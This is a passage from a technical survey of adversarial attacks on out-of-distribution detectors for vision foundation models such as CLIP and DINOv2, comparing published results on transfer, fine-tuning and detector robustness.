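The attacker needs to know the name of one label in the task, such as "beagle", and needs a model with a text encoder, so they cannot build this attack on DINOv2 alone. They do not need the other labels, any photographs of beagles, or the pretraining data.

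Inkawhich and colleagues built each image using two LAION models together, ViT-B/32 and ViT-H/14. They used 500 steps, compared with 20 for the ID→OOD attack. They kept the random resizing and also smoothed the gradient over 5×5-pixel blocks to make the result depend less on exact pixel positions. They state no perturbation limit (ε) for this attack. Such a limit matters less when the starting image is noise, because there is no picture to preserve. Sehwag and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who starts from noise can relax the limit.

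For each of two tasks, they made 1,000 images, spread evenly over the possible target labels. They used MCM as the detector and measured white-box success on ViT-H/14 and transfer success on OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

| Task | Attack | Chosen label ranked first | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | White-box | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| OxfordPets | Transfer | 77.8% | 79.6% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-20 | White-box | 100% | 0% | 100% |
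| ImageNet-20 | Transfer | 94.0% | 71.6% | 82.6% |

### Why noise can outscore a real photograph

In the white-box tests, MCM accepted every altered noise image, and the classifier gave each one the label the attacker had chosen. The AUROC was near zero, meaning that almost every noise image scored higher with MCM than almost every genuine photograph.

This is possible because genuine photographs do not match their labels very closely. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in somewhat separate regions (the modality gap), and even a well-matched image and caption usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) compared ten famous paintings with their titles, using a version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The real paintings had similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles,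 while a single image that the researchers had optimised from a random start had similarities of 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten.

A similarity of that size has a large effect on the MCM score when it applies to only one label. With the 37 breeds of OxfordPets and a temperature of 1, the lowest possible score is 0.027. A real photograph with a similarity of 0.30 to its own breed and 0.20 to each of the others scores about 0.030. An attacked image with a similarity of 0.50 to one breed and 0.20 to each of the others scores about 0.036.

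The effect disappears if the similarity is high for every label. Freiberger and colleagues designed their images to match many captions at once, so that one file could rank first in image searches for many different terms. MCM depends on how far the best match stands out from the rest, and these images match everything about equally well. From the similarities they published, the MCM score over the ten titles is about 0.118 for the real Mona Lisa and 0.103 for a fooling image made from an existing picture, where the minimum possible score is 0.100. MCM would therefore probably reject the fooling image, while a detector that used the plain highest similarity would accept it. Freiberger and colleagues did not test any such detector, but the calculation suggests why an attacker facing MCM should aim at one label, as Inkawhich and colleagues did.

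### What the transfer results mean

The transfer results are weaker but still serious. The same ViT-L/14 had an FPR95 of at most 9.6% on OxfordPets and 2.5% on ImageNet-20 with unaltered photographs from outside the task, compared with 69.4% and 82.6% with the attacked noise images. The most direct comparison would be with unaltered noise images, but Inkawhich and colleagues do not report how many of those MCM accepts. It probably accepts few, since plain noise in Freiberger and colleagues' test had similarities of only 0.13 to 0.18 with the ten titles, and no title stood out much.

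An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer needs an image that both passes the detector and gets the chosen label. For OxfordPets, at least 47.2% of the images must do both, because 77.8% and 69.4% add up to 47.2 points more than 100%. The true share is probably higher, since an image that strongly matches the chosen label tends to score well on MCM too. For ImageNet-20, the minimum is 76.6%. Pet breeds may be the harder target because they resemble one another. An image that another model represents as vaguely dog-like will match many breeds about equally, which can produce both the wrong breed and a low MCM score.

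On OxfordPets, clean pet photographs outscore the noise images about four times out of five (AUROC 79.6%), yet the detector accepts more than two thirds of the noise images (FPR95 69.4%).

Both are true because the threshold is so low. Suppose 100 clean photographs are ranked by score. A threshold that accepts 95 of them is just above the five lowest scores. A noise image that scores below 72 of the photographs and above the other 28 has the lower score in most of the comparisons that make up the AUROC, but it is still well above the threshold, so the detector accepts it.

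The detector rejected 30.6% of the noise images. Each of these scored below at least 95% of the clean photographs, so together they contribute between 29.1 and 30.6 points of the AUROC. The remaining 49 to 50.5 points come from the 69.4% that the detector accepted. These published figures imply that an accepted noise image scored, on average, below roughly 71% to 73% of the clean photographs.

A stricter threshold would stop more of these images, but it would also reject more genuine ones. To stop a noise image at the 28th position in the example, the detector would have to reject at least 28 of the 100 clean photographs. In the white-box case, no threshold helps, because the noise images score higher than nearly all the genuine ones.

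### Would anyone notice?

The main limit of the 2023 experiment is its starting point. The finished images contain some visible structure, but a person would see at a glance that they are not photographs of pets. Inkawhich and colleagues rightly argue that the images are therefore clear cases of OOD, which makes the detector's failure more striking. But because the images are so easy to recognize as out of place, the attack is limited to settings where nobody looks at them, or where the attacker does not mind being noticed, as in the Clarifai scenario.

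Many vision systems accept images that no person checks. Freiberger and colleagues point out that an attacker can put images online for a search engine to collect, or upload them through a web form. But to fool a human reviewer as well as the detector, the attacker has to start from an ordinary photograph and change it only slightly.

Freiberger and colleagues used PGD with ε = 15/255 to alter an existing image so that ViT-L/14 would match it to 25 ImageNet labels at once. The altered image had a higher similarity to those labels than 99.76% of the genuine photographs in the 25 categories. It still clearly resembled a natural image, though it had unnatural patterns on the surface. Values of ε at or below 10/255 gave poor results, possibly because one image had to match so many labels.

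Aiming at a single text seems much easier. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered ordinary images to move their embeddings towards that of a chosen text. Their white-box objective is essentially the Towards Target term alone. Against ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which place sound in the same embedding space as images and text, more than 99% of the altered inputs got the chosen label at standard perturbation budgets.

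The attack also transferred to models it was not built on. Images built on OpenCLIP models fooled ImageBind's zero-shot classifier 100% of the time and AudioCLIP's 90%. The 100% figure is less surprising because ImageBind's developers initialised its image encoder from CLIP. Zhang and colleagues combined transfer with repeated queries to attack Titan, Amazon's proprietary embedding model, and succeeded on 42% of their examples. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues later cut the attack's success on ImageBind to near zero by passing each input through a generative model first (*Breaking the Illusion*, 2025).

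Zhang and colleagues measured whether the classifier chose the attacker's label, which does not show whether a detector would have accepted the image. But they found that an attacked image can be much closer to its target text than any genuinely matching image is to its own text. MCM accepted the noise images because of this kind of closeness, so it would probably accept many of these altered photographs too.

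No published test seems to check this directly by altering natural photographs to match one label of a CLIP model and reporting how many of the results MCM accepts. Lee and colleagues used common image noise in 2025, which does not aim at any label. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work and describes research on MCM and its successors as mainly concerned with OOD images rather than adversarial ones.

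Attacks that start from natural images exist for other detectors. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, and Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, targeted the detectors' scores directly. The second paper did so on ResNet classifiers trained for a fixed set of labels.

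Inkawhich and colleagues left natural starting images to future work, but expect the result to depend on how the starting image relates to the target label. Getting a picture of a wolf accepted as a "dog" may take a much smaller change than getting a picture of a bicycle accepted as one. A test that used only distant pairs, such as plants and pets, could therefore make the detector look safer than it is.

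## How much must the attacker know about the target?

The Away From Start attack needs only an image and an encoder, so the attacker mainly needs to find out which backbone the target uses. If they can't, they can build the perturbation on another public model and hope it also works on the target. Unlike the attack on Clarifai's content filter, neither approach requires sending the target test images first.

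Researchers have tested several versions of this threat. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) considers users who fine-tune the backbone, meaning they continue training its weights on their own task. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) varies what the attacker knows about how the user trained the system. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets the backbone's inner workings as well as its embeddings. The most recent test, *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio et al., 2026), concerns systems that use a frozen backbone to tell AI-generated images from real ones.

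| Study | Model used to build the attack | What else the attacker needs | Target's backbone | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, ID→OOD | The target's backbone or others | Nothing | Frozen | 16/255 |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, OOD→ID | The target's backbone or others | The name of one label | Frozen | Not stated |
| Pulfer and colleagues | The target's backbone or another | Sample images, to compute an average embedding | Frozen or fine-tuned | 8/255 |
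| Silva and colleagues | The target's backbone or another | Nothing | Frozen | 2/255 or 8/255 |
| Arakelyan and colleagues | The target's backbone | Varies from nothing to the full training recipe | Frozen or fine-tuned | Taken from earlier studies |
| Ban and Dong | The target's backbone before fine-tuning | Images from the pretraining data | Fine-tuned | About 13/255 |
| Musso and colleagues | The target's backbone or another | Examples of real and AI-generated images | Frozen | 8/255 |

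Only Inkawhich and colleagues measured the decisions of an OOD detector. The other studies mostly counted wrong answers.

### Guessing the backbone

Inkawhich and colleagues argue that an attacker can often guess the backbone. Few organisations can afford to pretrain models of this size, and users download them from a small number of sites, mainly Hugging Face and torch.hub. Many users also have little reason to change the weights, since Meta promoted DINOv2 as working well without fine-tuning.

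An attacker can use Hugging Face's public download counts to choose which models to target first. On June 9, 2023, a few of its ten most popular zero-shot image classifiers had far more downloads than the others. The two main suppliers, OpenAI and LAION, both used standard ViTs. This approach still makes sense if most users choose from a few popular models, but an attacker in 2026 would need an up-to-date list because users can now choose newer backbones such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3.

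A wrong guess about the target model weakens the attack more on some tasks than on others. When the attacker used LAION's ViT-H/14 to create the attack on OxfordPets, the detector rejected 98.7% of attacked images if the target was the same model and an average of 89.8% if it was one of seven other CLIP models. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 85.3% and 54.5%. The next table shows the average FNR95 on CLIP models that the attacker had not used.

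| Source of the attack | OxfordPets | Food101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 76.5% | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| LAION ViT-B/32 | 84.2% | 91.8% | 65.1% | 49.7% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 89.8% | 91.3% | 76.8% | 54.5% |
| Both LAION models | 96.2% | 97.2% | 87.7% | 66.6% |
| Both LAION models and DINOv2 | 96.8% | 97.4% | 91.5% | 68.1% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was the most downloaded of these models in 2023, so it is a sensible guess at what a target uses. But on every task, it was the worst of the six models used individually to build attacks. On OxfordPets, perturbations built on LAION's ViT-H/14 made OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reject 96.0% of images, slightly more than the 93.5% for perturbations built on ViT-L/14 itself.

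Knowing the exact model guarantees an attacker more wrong labels but not always more rejections. LAION's ViT-B/32 is a stronger example of this. Perturbations built on it got 69.3% of pet images rejected when it was also the target, compared with an average of 84.2% on the seven other models. Accuracy was 1.0% on ViT-B/32 itself and 31.6% on the others. Many of the white-box images pass the detector with a wrong breed, whereas a transferred perturbation is less precise and probably leaves more images matching no breed well.

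### Combining several source models

An attacker who is unsure of the target model can optimize one perturbation against several models at once, so that each PGD step lowers the similarity between the perturbed and original embeddings in all of them. A perturbation that works on several models is less likely to depend on features specific to one model.

The averages in the table slightly overstate the benefit, because the two-model attack has one fewer target than the single-model attacks. The gain is still substantial on the same six targets, where the pair averages 96.2% on OxfordPets and 87.7% on ImageNet-20, compared with about 91% and 79% for ViT-H/14 alone.

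Attacks made with the pair also transferred to ConvNeXt models, whose architecture differs from both sources. On OxfordPets, the two ConvNeXt models rejected 95.6% and 95.3% of the attacked images, about as many as the ViTs. On ImageNet-20, they rejected 82.0% and 80.2%, compared with 89.3% to 92.0% for the ViTs. Adding DINOv2 to the sources raised the larger ConvNeXt's rejection rate to 88.7%, even though DINOv2 is a ViT and was not trained on captions.

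### Transfer to DINOv2 and SWAG

Inkawhich and colleagues then attacked OxfordPets classifiers built on two models from outside the CLIP family, DINOv2 and SWAG. DINOv2 learned from images alone, by training one network to match another's output on different views of the same picture. SWAG learned to predict the hashtags people had attached to photographs. The targets used the large version of each model. When the attacker used DINOv2 or SWAG as a source, it was the smaller base version, so the attack had to transfer to a different model even if the attacker had guessed the family correctly. The table gives FNR95 at ε = 16/255.

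| Source of the attack | DINOv2, linear probe | DINOv2, nearest neighbours | SWAG, linear probe | SWAG, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LAION CLIP models | 79.2% | 47.8% | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 57.8% | 75.9% | 44.4% |
| SWAG | 45.9% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 | 95.5% | 65.5% | 91.6% | 74.2% |
| Two CLIP models and SWAG | 84.6% | 51.6% | 91.6% | 76.9% |

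Attacks made with the two CLIP models caused a linear probe on either target to reject most pet images. Against SWAG, these attacks worked better than attacks made with SWAG's smaller version, though this compares two source models with one. Against DINOv2, guessing the model family correctly helped a lot, while an attacker who guessed SWAG got fewer than half of the images rejected.

Adding a differently trained model to the attacker's ensemble usually improves transfer and rarely weakens the attack much. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that such ensembles are "(always)" better for transfer, but their own results contain exceptions. On the SWAG nearest-neighbour classifier, adding DINOv2 to the two CLIP models lowered FNR95 from 76.7% to 74.2%, although it also caused more misclassification, reducing accuracy on the attacked images from 11.6% to 4.9%. The exceptions among the CLIP targets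 are smaller, such as a drop in FNR95 from 97.4% to 96.8% on OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

The nearest-neighbour columns need more caution. Inkawhich and colleagues computed these scores with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, but do not state how many neighbours they used. By default, the library gives each of the five nearest neighbours an equal vote, so the winning label's share can only be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

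Scores this coarse make it hard to set a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images. Suppose 90 of 100 clean images get a unanimous vote and another 7 get four votes out of five. Requiring a unanimous vote rejects 10 images and requiring at least four votes rejects 3, so no threshold rejects exactly 5. If the experiment used the default, FNR95 for nearest neighbours may reflect a stricter or looser threshold than FNR95 for the linear probe.

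Because the votes are equal, distance also has no effect on the score. An embedding far from every stored photograph still has five nearest neighbours, and if all five are beagles, it gets the highest possible score.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is not necessarily safer, despite its lower FNR95. When DINOv2 was both the source and the target family, the classifier labelled only 3.7% of attacked images correctly, but the detector accepted 42.2% of all attacked images, so at least 38.5% passed with a wrong breed. The corresponding minimum for the linear probe is 4.1%.

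### Weaker transfer in later studies

Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer more broadly in 2025 and found much less of it. Their attack lost little effectiveness when the attacker didn't know the task, whether that was classification or outlining objects.

Not knowing the backbone weakened attacks much more. Pulfer and colleagues built attacks on each of 18 models from seven pretraining methods and tried them on all the others. At the strength they usually used, a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the attacks transferred irregularly and only moderately well at best. Transfer was more common between models of different sizes from the same pretraining method, but even then it wasn't reliable.

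They then allowed a root-mean-square change of about 6.4 and tried better search methods, using iBOT, an image-only model, as the source. One method adds momentum, so each step follows accumulated gradients instead of only the latest one. Another, SIA, randomly transforms separate blocks of the image during the search, which makes the perturbation less dependent on exact details. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, for DINOv2 and two other image-only models.

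| Search method | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Plain PGD | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| PGD-style search with momentum | 50.5% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| SIA | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

The search method matters as much as the choice of source model. Inkawhich and colleagues used momentum, random resizing and usually more than one source model, and they allowed changes of up to 16 on the same scale. These advantages probably explain most of the gap between the two studies' results, so the strong transfer reported in 2023 may not hold for small perturbations.

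Silva and colleagues tried a different target inside the backbone. A ViT repeatedly updates its representation of each image patch with a weighted mixture of the others. The weights, called attention, determine which parts of the image influence one another. The attack records the attention weights A for the original image and then looks for a perturbation whose weights A′ overlap with them as little as possible. Apart from a scaling factor, it minimises

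Σ A(r, c) · A′(r, c)

where the sum runs over all pairs of patches r and c, and over the model's parallel sets of weights. If one patch originally gave three patches weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, leaving them unchanged contributes 0.66 to the sum. Changing them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 contributes only 0.17. Because the weights must add up to one, taking attention away from the important patches gives it to less relevant ones. A second term moves the image's embedding away from its original position, and the search balances the two terms at every step.

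At ε = 2/255, the combined attack fooled three ViT classifiers on 97.4% to 98.4% of images without using any labels. Attacking only the embedding fooled them on 96.5% to 98.1% of images, and attacking only attention fooled them on 83.5% to 86.4%. The attention term mattered more for captioning and outlining objects, which depend on where things are in the picture. OOD detectors such as MCM use only the embedding of the whole image, so targeting attention would probably add little against them.

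In Silva and colleagues' tests, an attack built using CLIP ViT-B/16 transferred very poorly to other models. The attack counted as successful when a photograph no longer retrieved a correct caption as its first result. It succeeded on 99.1% of photographs against ViT-B/16 itself, but on only 6.4% against a convolutional CLIP model, and on 5.5% and 2.4% against TCL and ALBEF, two other models trained on images and text. Even SGA, an attack that also uses the captions, succeeded on only 11.2% against the convolutional CLIP. Silva and colleagues' other retrieval tests mostly used a perturbation budget of 2/255, an eighth of Inkawhich and colleagues' budget.

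An attacker who lacks a model's gradients cannot easily make up for them with queries. In the same study, two attacks that estimated gradients from CLIP's outputs left it with more than 40% accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, while the attacks that used its gradients directly mostly reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Why perturbations transfer between different models

Inkawhich and colleagues were surprised that attacks built on CLIP worked on DINOv2 and SWAG, because the three models are trained so differently. They suggest that the models still learn partly similar features. A perturbation that disrupts a shared feature would then disrupt every model that uses it.

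Shared architecture is another likely reason. Their attack from two ViTs remained effective at smaller budgets against a third ViT than against a ConvNeXt. But architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks transferred irregularly even among ViTs.

Transfer is also asymmetrical. On OxfordPets, attacks built on LAION's ViT-H/14 caused OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to reject 96.0% of images, but attacks in the opposite direction caused only 63.6% to be rejected. If transfer depended only on shared features, the two figures should be closer. The source model must also affect whether PGD finds a perturbation that disrupts those features or one that exploits a peculiarity of that model.

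Musso and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in 2026. Their attack succeeded about 56% of the time when transferred between CLIP and Swin, another type of vision transformer. Attacks built on either model fooled DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time, while attacks built on DINOv2 fooled CLIP 31% of the time and Swin 28%. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 is harder to attack because its training makes it represent the structure of objects. They also point to its register tokens, extra inputs that reduce irregularities in its attention. Both might make its output change more smoothly as the image changes.

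They did not test these explanations, and DINOv2's apparent resistance may be partly due to a weak attack. Even their white-box PGD, with 14 steps, fooled the DINOv2 system only 62% of the time. Pulfer and colleagues' direct attack on a DINOv2 classifier used 50 steps and reduced its accuracy to zero, but the tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these studies includes DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, and the results for DINOv2 vary too much to predict how DINOv3 would behave.

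### When knowing the backbone is not enough

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much each additional piece of knowledge about the target helps an attacker. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between a target and a proxy, a classifier that the attacker trains on the same backbone to imitate the target. Attacks through a proxy weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the user had trained the whole target or only its final layers. Not knowing the user's dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of final layers had little effect.

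An attack on the backbone alone, with nearly the same objective as Away From Start, did better than almost all the proxies. In a further test, it was on average at least as effective as a proxy trained with the target's recipe. That proxy started from the same public backbone, so the result shows only that an attacker who has the backbone gains little from knowing the rest of the recipe. The evidence that the attack beats query-based methods is weaker, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed those methods only 10 queries per image, and such methods commonly need at least 1,000.

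This conclusion can change with the task. Musso and colleagues ran the same backbone attack on systems that label images as real or AI-generated. It succeeded on 50% of images with CLIP, 51% with Swin and 28% with DINOv2. Moving an image's embedding away from its starting point changes what the image appears to show, but doesn't necessarily make a real photograph look artificial.

The attack worked much better with a small trainable layer added on top of the backbone. This layer was trained to place each image near the embedding of a matching sentence, "The image is real" or "The image is fake". PGD then altered each image to move its embedding from the correct sentence to the wrong one. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with CLIP, 99% with Swin and 56% with DINOv2. With CLIP, 100 real and 100 fake training images were enough for a 98.5% success rate. Success fell to 70% when the attacker's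 images came from different sources than the target's and the attacker did not know how the target's developers had modified their training images.

An attacker who only wants an image rejected probably does not need this extra step, since almost any direction will do.

### Fine-tuned backbones

Fine-tuning makes the user's model differ from the public one, which could protect it. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by building attacks on three public backbones and using those attacks against versions of the backbones fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some versions were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changed all the weights in the others. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images.

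| Backbone | Not fine-tuned | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning defeated most of the attacks, while LoRA gave almost no protection. Arakelyan and colleagues also found that attacks through proxies were much weaker on fully fine-tuned models. But they report that their backbone attack remained effective regardless of how the user had trained the target, which conflicts with Pulfer and colleagues' result. Most of the backbones Arakelyan and colleagues used were older convolutional networks, which may explain some of the difference.

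An attacker who expects fine-tuning can also prepare for it. Ban and Dong compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that the weights changed least in the earliest layers, which detect simple features such as edges and textures. They therefore attacked the first layer instead of the final embedding. Their method looks for a single perturbation δ that makes the first layer's output f₁ as large as possible on average:

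maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over many images x, with no entry of δ larger than ε

The attacker computes δ once and adds it to every image. Ban and Dong also included random noise images with varying brightness and contrast in the search for δ, which kept it from depending on the colours typical of the pretraining images.

Ban and Dong tested the attack on models they had fine-tuned for ten datasets. The average error rate on altered images was 72.2% for a ResNet-101, 77.8% for a ResNet-50 and 95.3% for an MAE ViT. These averages include mistakes the models would have made anyway, and Ban and Dong reported the best result from several stages of the search. Error rates also varied widely between datasets. The ResNet-101 had an error rate of 95.0% on OxfordPets but only 11.4% on photographs of house numbers.

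The MAE results are the most informative because both studies used that model. After full fine-tuning, MAE kept 87.3% accuracy under Pulfer and colleagues' attack on the final embedding, but it was wrong on 95.3% of images under Ban and Dong's attack on the first layer. The studies used different budgets and datasets, so the choice of layer may not be the only cause. Still, full fine-tuning seems to stop attacks on the final embedding much better than attacks designed to survive fine-tuning.

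## Are some detectors harder to fool than others?

An attacker who knows the backbone may also know or guess which score the detector uses. They can then raise or lower that score directly, which researchers call an end-to-end attack. These attacks give the fairest comparison between detectors, since a detector can look robust to other attacks only because they push the embedding in a direction that its score penalises.

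Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, used the same kind of gradient steps as PGD to change the detector's own score. Making the score more typical of the task can help get an unrelated image accepted, and making it less typical can help get a task image rejected. Using the Mahalanobis distance as the score, Fort raised it for a photograph of a crab, which belonged to the task, from about 1,000 (typical of task images) to about 2,800 (typical of outsiders). Fort also lowered it for a photograph of an airplane, which did not belong, from about 2,800 to about 600.

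### Four scores under the same attack

Fort's systematic comparison covers only attacks that make a detector accept out-of-distribution images. CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset, and the attacked images were 128 photographs from CIFAR-10. The two datasets share a style but no categories, so their images differ only in subject. People can tell them apart with an AUROC of about 96%. Fort ran a 30-step attack against each detection score and compared the results at a perturbation limit of ε = 1/255, a sixteenth of the limit Inkawhich and colleagues usually used.

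| Detector score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% | more than 84 |
| MSP | 94.3% | 27.5% | 66.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% | 56.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% | 25.3 |

The four scores were within four points of one another before the attack, but more than 60 points separated the best from the worst afterwards. With only 128 attacked images, each figure could be off by a few points, but most of the gaps are much larger than that.

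MSP and the two Mahalanobis scores used the same backbone, a large ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, so the differences between them come from the scores. CLIP is a different model without that fine-tuning, so its last place may be due to the backbone as much as the score. CLIP's embeddings are generally easy to move. In 2026, Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP's classifications and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 65.0% to 0.1%.

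Fort computed the CLIP score differently from MCM, subtracting the image's highest similarity to any of the ten outsider names from its highest similarity to any of the 100 task names. A photograph of an airplane might have a similarity of 0.22 to "rocket", a task label, and 0.29 to "airplane", an outsider name, for a score of −0.07. An attack that changed these similarities to 0.30 and 0.20 would raise the score to +0.10. This detector did worst even though it was given the outsiders' true names, which a real user would not have.

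### What the relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts

The plain Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class average. The relative version subtracts the embedding's distance from the ID data as a whole:

RMDₖ = dₖ² − d₀², where d₀² = (z − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀)

Here dₖ² is the squared distance from class k, μ₀ is the average of all ID embeddings regardless of label, and C₀ is their covariance matrix. As with the plain distance, the detector uses the smallest value over all classes.

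A small example shows how the subtraction limits the attacker. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions. On the first, dogs average +2 and cats −2, each with a variance of 1, so the two groups combined have a variance of 5. On the second, both average 0 with a variance of 1. An outsider lies at 0 on the first dimension and 4 on the second. Its plain distance is 2² + 4² = 20, and its distance from the data as a whole is 0²/5 + 4² = 16. Its relative distance is therefore 20 − 16 = 4.

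If the attacker moves the outsider to 0 on the second dimension, the plain distance drops from 20 to 4, which may be enough to get it accepted. But the distance from the data as a whole also drops by 16, so the relative distance stays at 4. To lower the relative distance, the attacker has to move the embedding along the first dimension, towards dogs or cats. Moving the original embedding to +2 on that dimension gives a relative distance of 16 − 16.8 = −0.8.

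The relative distance may hold up better because making an image look generally ordinary does not help the attacker, who has to make it look like a particular class. Fort did not test this explanation.

The advantage was much smaller when the outsiders were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The attack lowered AUROC from 97.2% to 43.2% for the relative distance and from 99.4% to 34.5% for the plain distance, leaving the relative distance ahead by 8.7 points, compared with 30.5 on CIFAR-10. Fort gives no explanation. Perhaps house numbers are easier to push towards a class because they contain no strongly recognisable object for the attack to override.

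The same attack was more effective on images of house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs, even though house numbers look much less like the task's images. This is weak evidence against the natural assumption that an attacker must change an out-of-distribution image more when it is less similar to the task's images.

### Two detectors, or fewer pixels

Averaging two detectors' scores improved robustness with both relative and plain Mahalanobis distance. Fort combined a ViT with a ResNet–ViT hybrid and attacked the average directly. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the two models had AUROCs of 69.8% and 68.5% separately and 78.6% together after the attack. With plain Mahalanobis distance, the AUROCs were 56.1%, 54.9% and 68.7%.

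The combined relative detector fell from 97.69% to 78.64%, the smallest loss in this test. That is a drop of 19.05 points, although the paper prints it as 9.05. Combining two models probably helps because a change that fools one does not always fool the other. A larger budget makes it easier to fool both, as Inkawhich and colleagues' attacks on several models at once show.

Fort found that two Mahalanobis detectors were harder to fool when the attacker could change only the original photograph's pixels. CIFAR photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, and the ViT takes images of 384 by 384, so the software enlarges each photograph first. In the main comparison, Fort altered the enlarged image, which has 442,368 colour values. In a test with 32 photographs, Fort altered the original, which has 3,072 values, and then enlarged it. At the same ε, this raised the AUROC under attack from 41.3% to 93.1%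 for plain Mahalanobis and from 71.8% to 90.1% for relative Mahalanobis.

Enlarging the photograph spreads each original pixel over an area of roughly 12 by 12 pixels. An attacker who edits the enlarged image can choose the best direction for each of those 144 pixels separately, while one who edits the original has to move them together. If the best directions within each area were random, most would cancel out, and editing the original would achieve only about a twelfth of the effect.

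The severe results at ε = 1/255 therefore depend on the attacker being able to edit the image at the model's full resolution. This is possible if the system accepts large files or if the attacker can alter images after the resizing step. A system that only receives 32-pixel images would be much harder to attack with so small a perturbation. But most cameras produce images larger than 384 pixels, which gives attackers more values to change.

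### A misleading success for Mahalanobis

Attacks aimed only at the classifier can reverse Fort's ranking. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors against such attacks. They altered ImageNet photographs with PGD at ε = 4/255, which made a ResNet-50 mislabel nearly all of them, and measured how well each detector separated the altered photographs from clean ones.

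Plain Mahalanobis separated the altered photographs from the clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.95%, and relative Mahalanobis reached 95.2%. MSP scored 4.1% and the energy score 0.1%, because both methods rated the altered photographs as more typical than the clean ones.

PGD probably pushed the embeddings far outside the normal range of any class while making the classifier very confident, and the Mahalanobis distance is large for such embeddings. But against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, plain Mahalanobis scored 49.2%, no better than chance, and relative Mahalanobis scored 65.1%. The 99.95% score is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would detect an attacker who deliberately keeps the distance low, as Fort did.

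### Rotations, shifts and colours

A limit on pixel changes also excludes many simple ways to alter an image. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) searched for combinations of rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing that would fool a detector, and separately for colour changes that would do so. Each search adjusted only four or five settings, rather than thousands of pixel values. They used CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers and celebrity faces as the outliers.

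They guided the search with what they call an adversarial distribution, which gives each combination of settings z a probability

p(z) ∝ exp(−f(g(z))/T)

Here g(z) is the altered image, f is the detector's score, which in this case is higher for outsiders, and T is a temperature, set to 1. Settings that make an outsider look typical of the task are therefore more probable. The search takes random steps through the settings. It accepts every step that makes the image look more typical and occasionally one that makes it look less typical, which helps it escape local optima. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the most typical-looking image it has found. The search requires the detector's scores but not its gradients.

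The table shows AUROC for house numbers. The pixel changes had a limit of about 2.5/255.

| Detector | Clean | Pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale, shear | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 66.4% |
| ACET | 96.6% | 90.5% | 75.3% | 86.8% |
| CEDA | 98.7% | 69.0% | 63.6% | 91.2% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% |
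| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% |

Yoon and colleagues describe GOOD, ACET and CEDA as detectors trained to withstand small pixel changes. All three did worse under rotations and shifts, and the drop was even larger on faces for CEDA (from 98.1% to 34.3%) and ACET (from 98.6% to 59.3%). ATOM, whose training also includes attacked images, still scored 90.8% on house numbers and 86.7% on faces. CSI resisted rotations and shifts, probably because its training used similar transformations, but it did not resist pixel changes.

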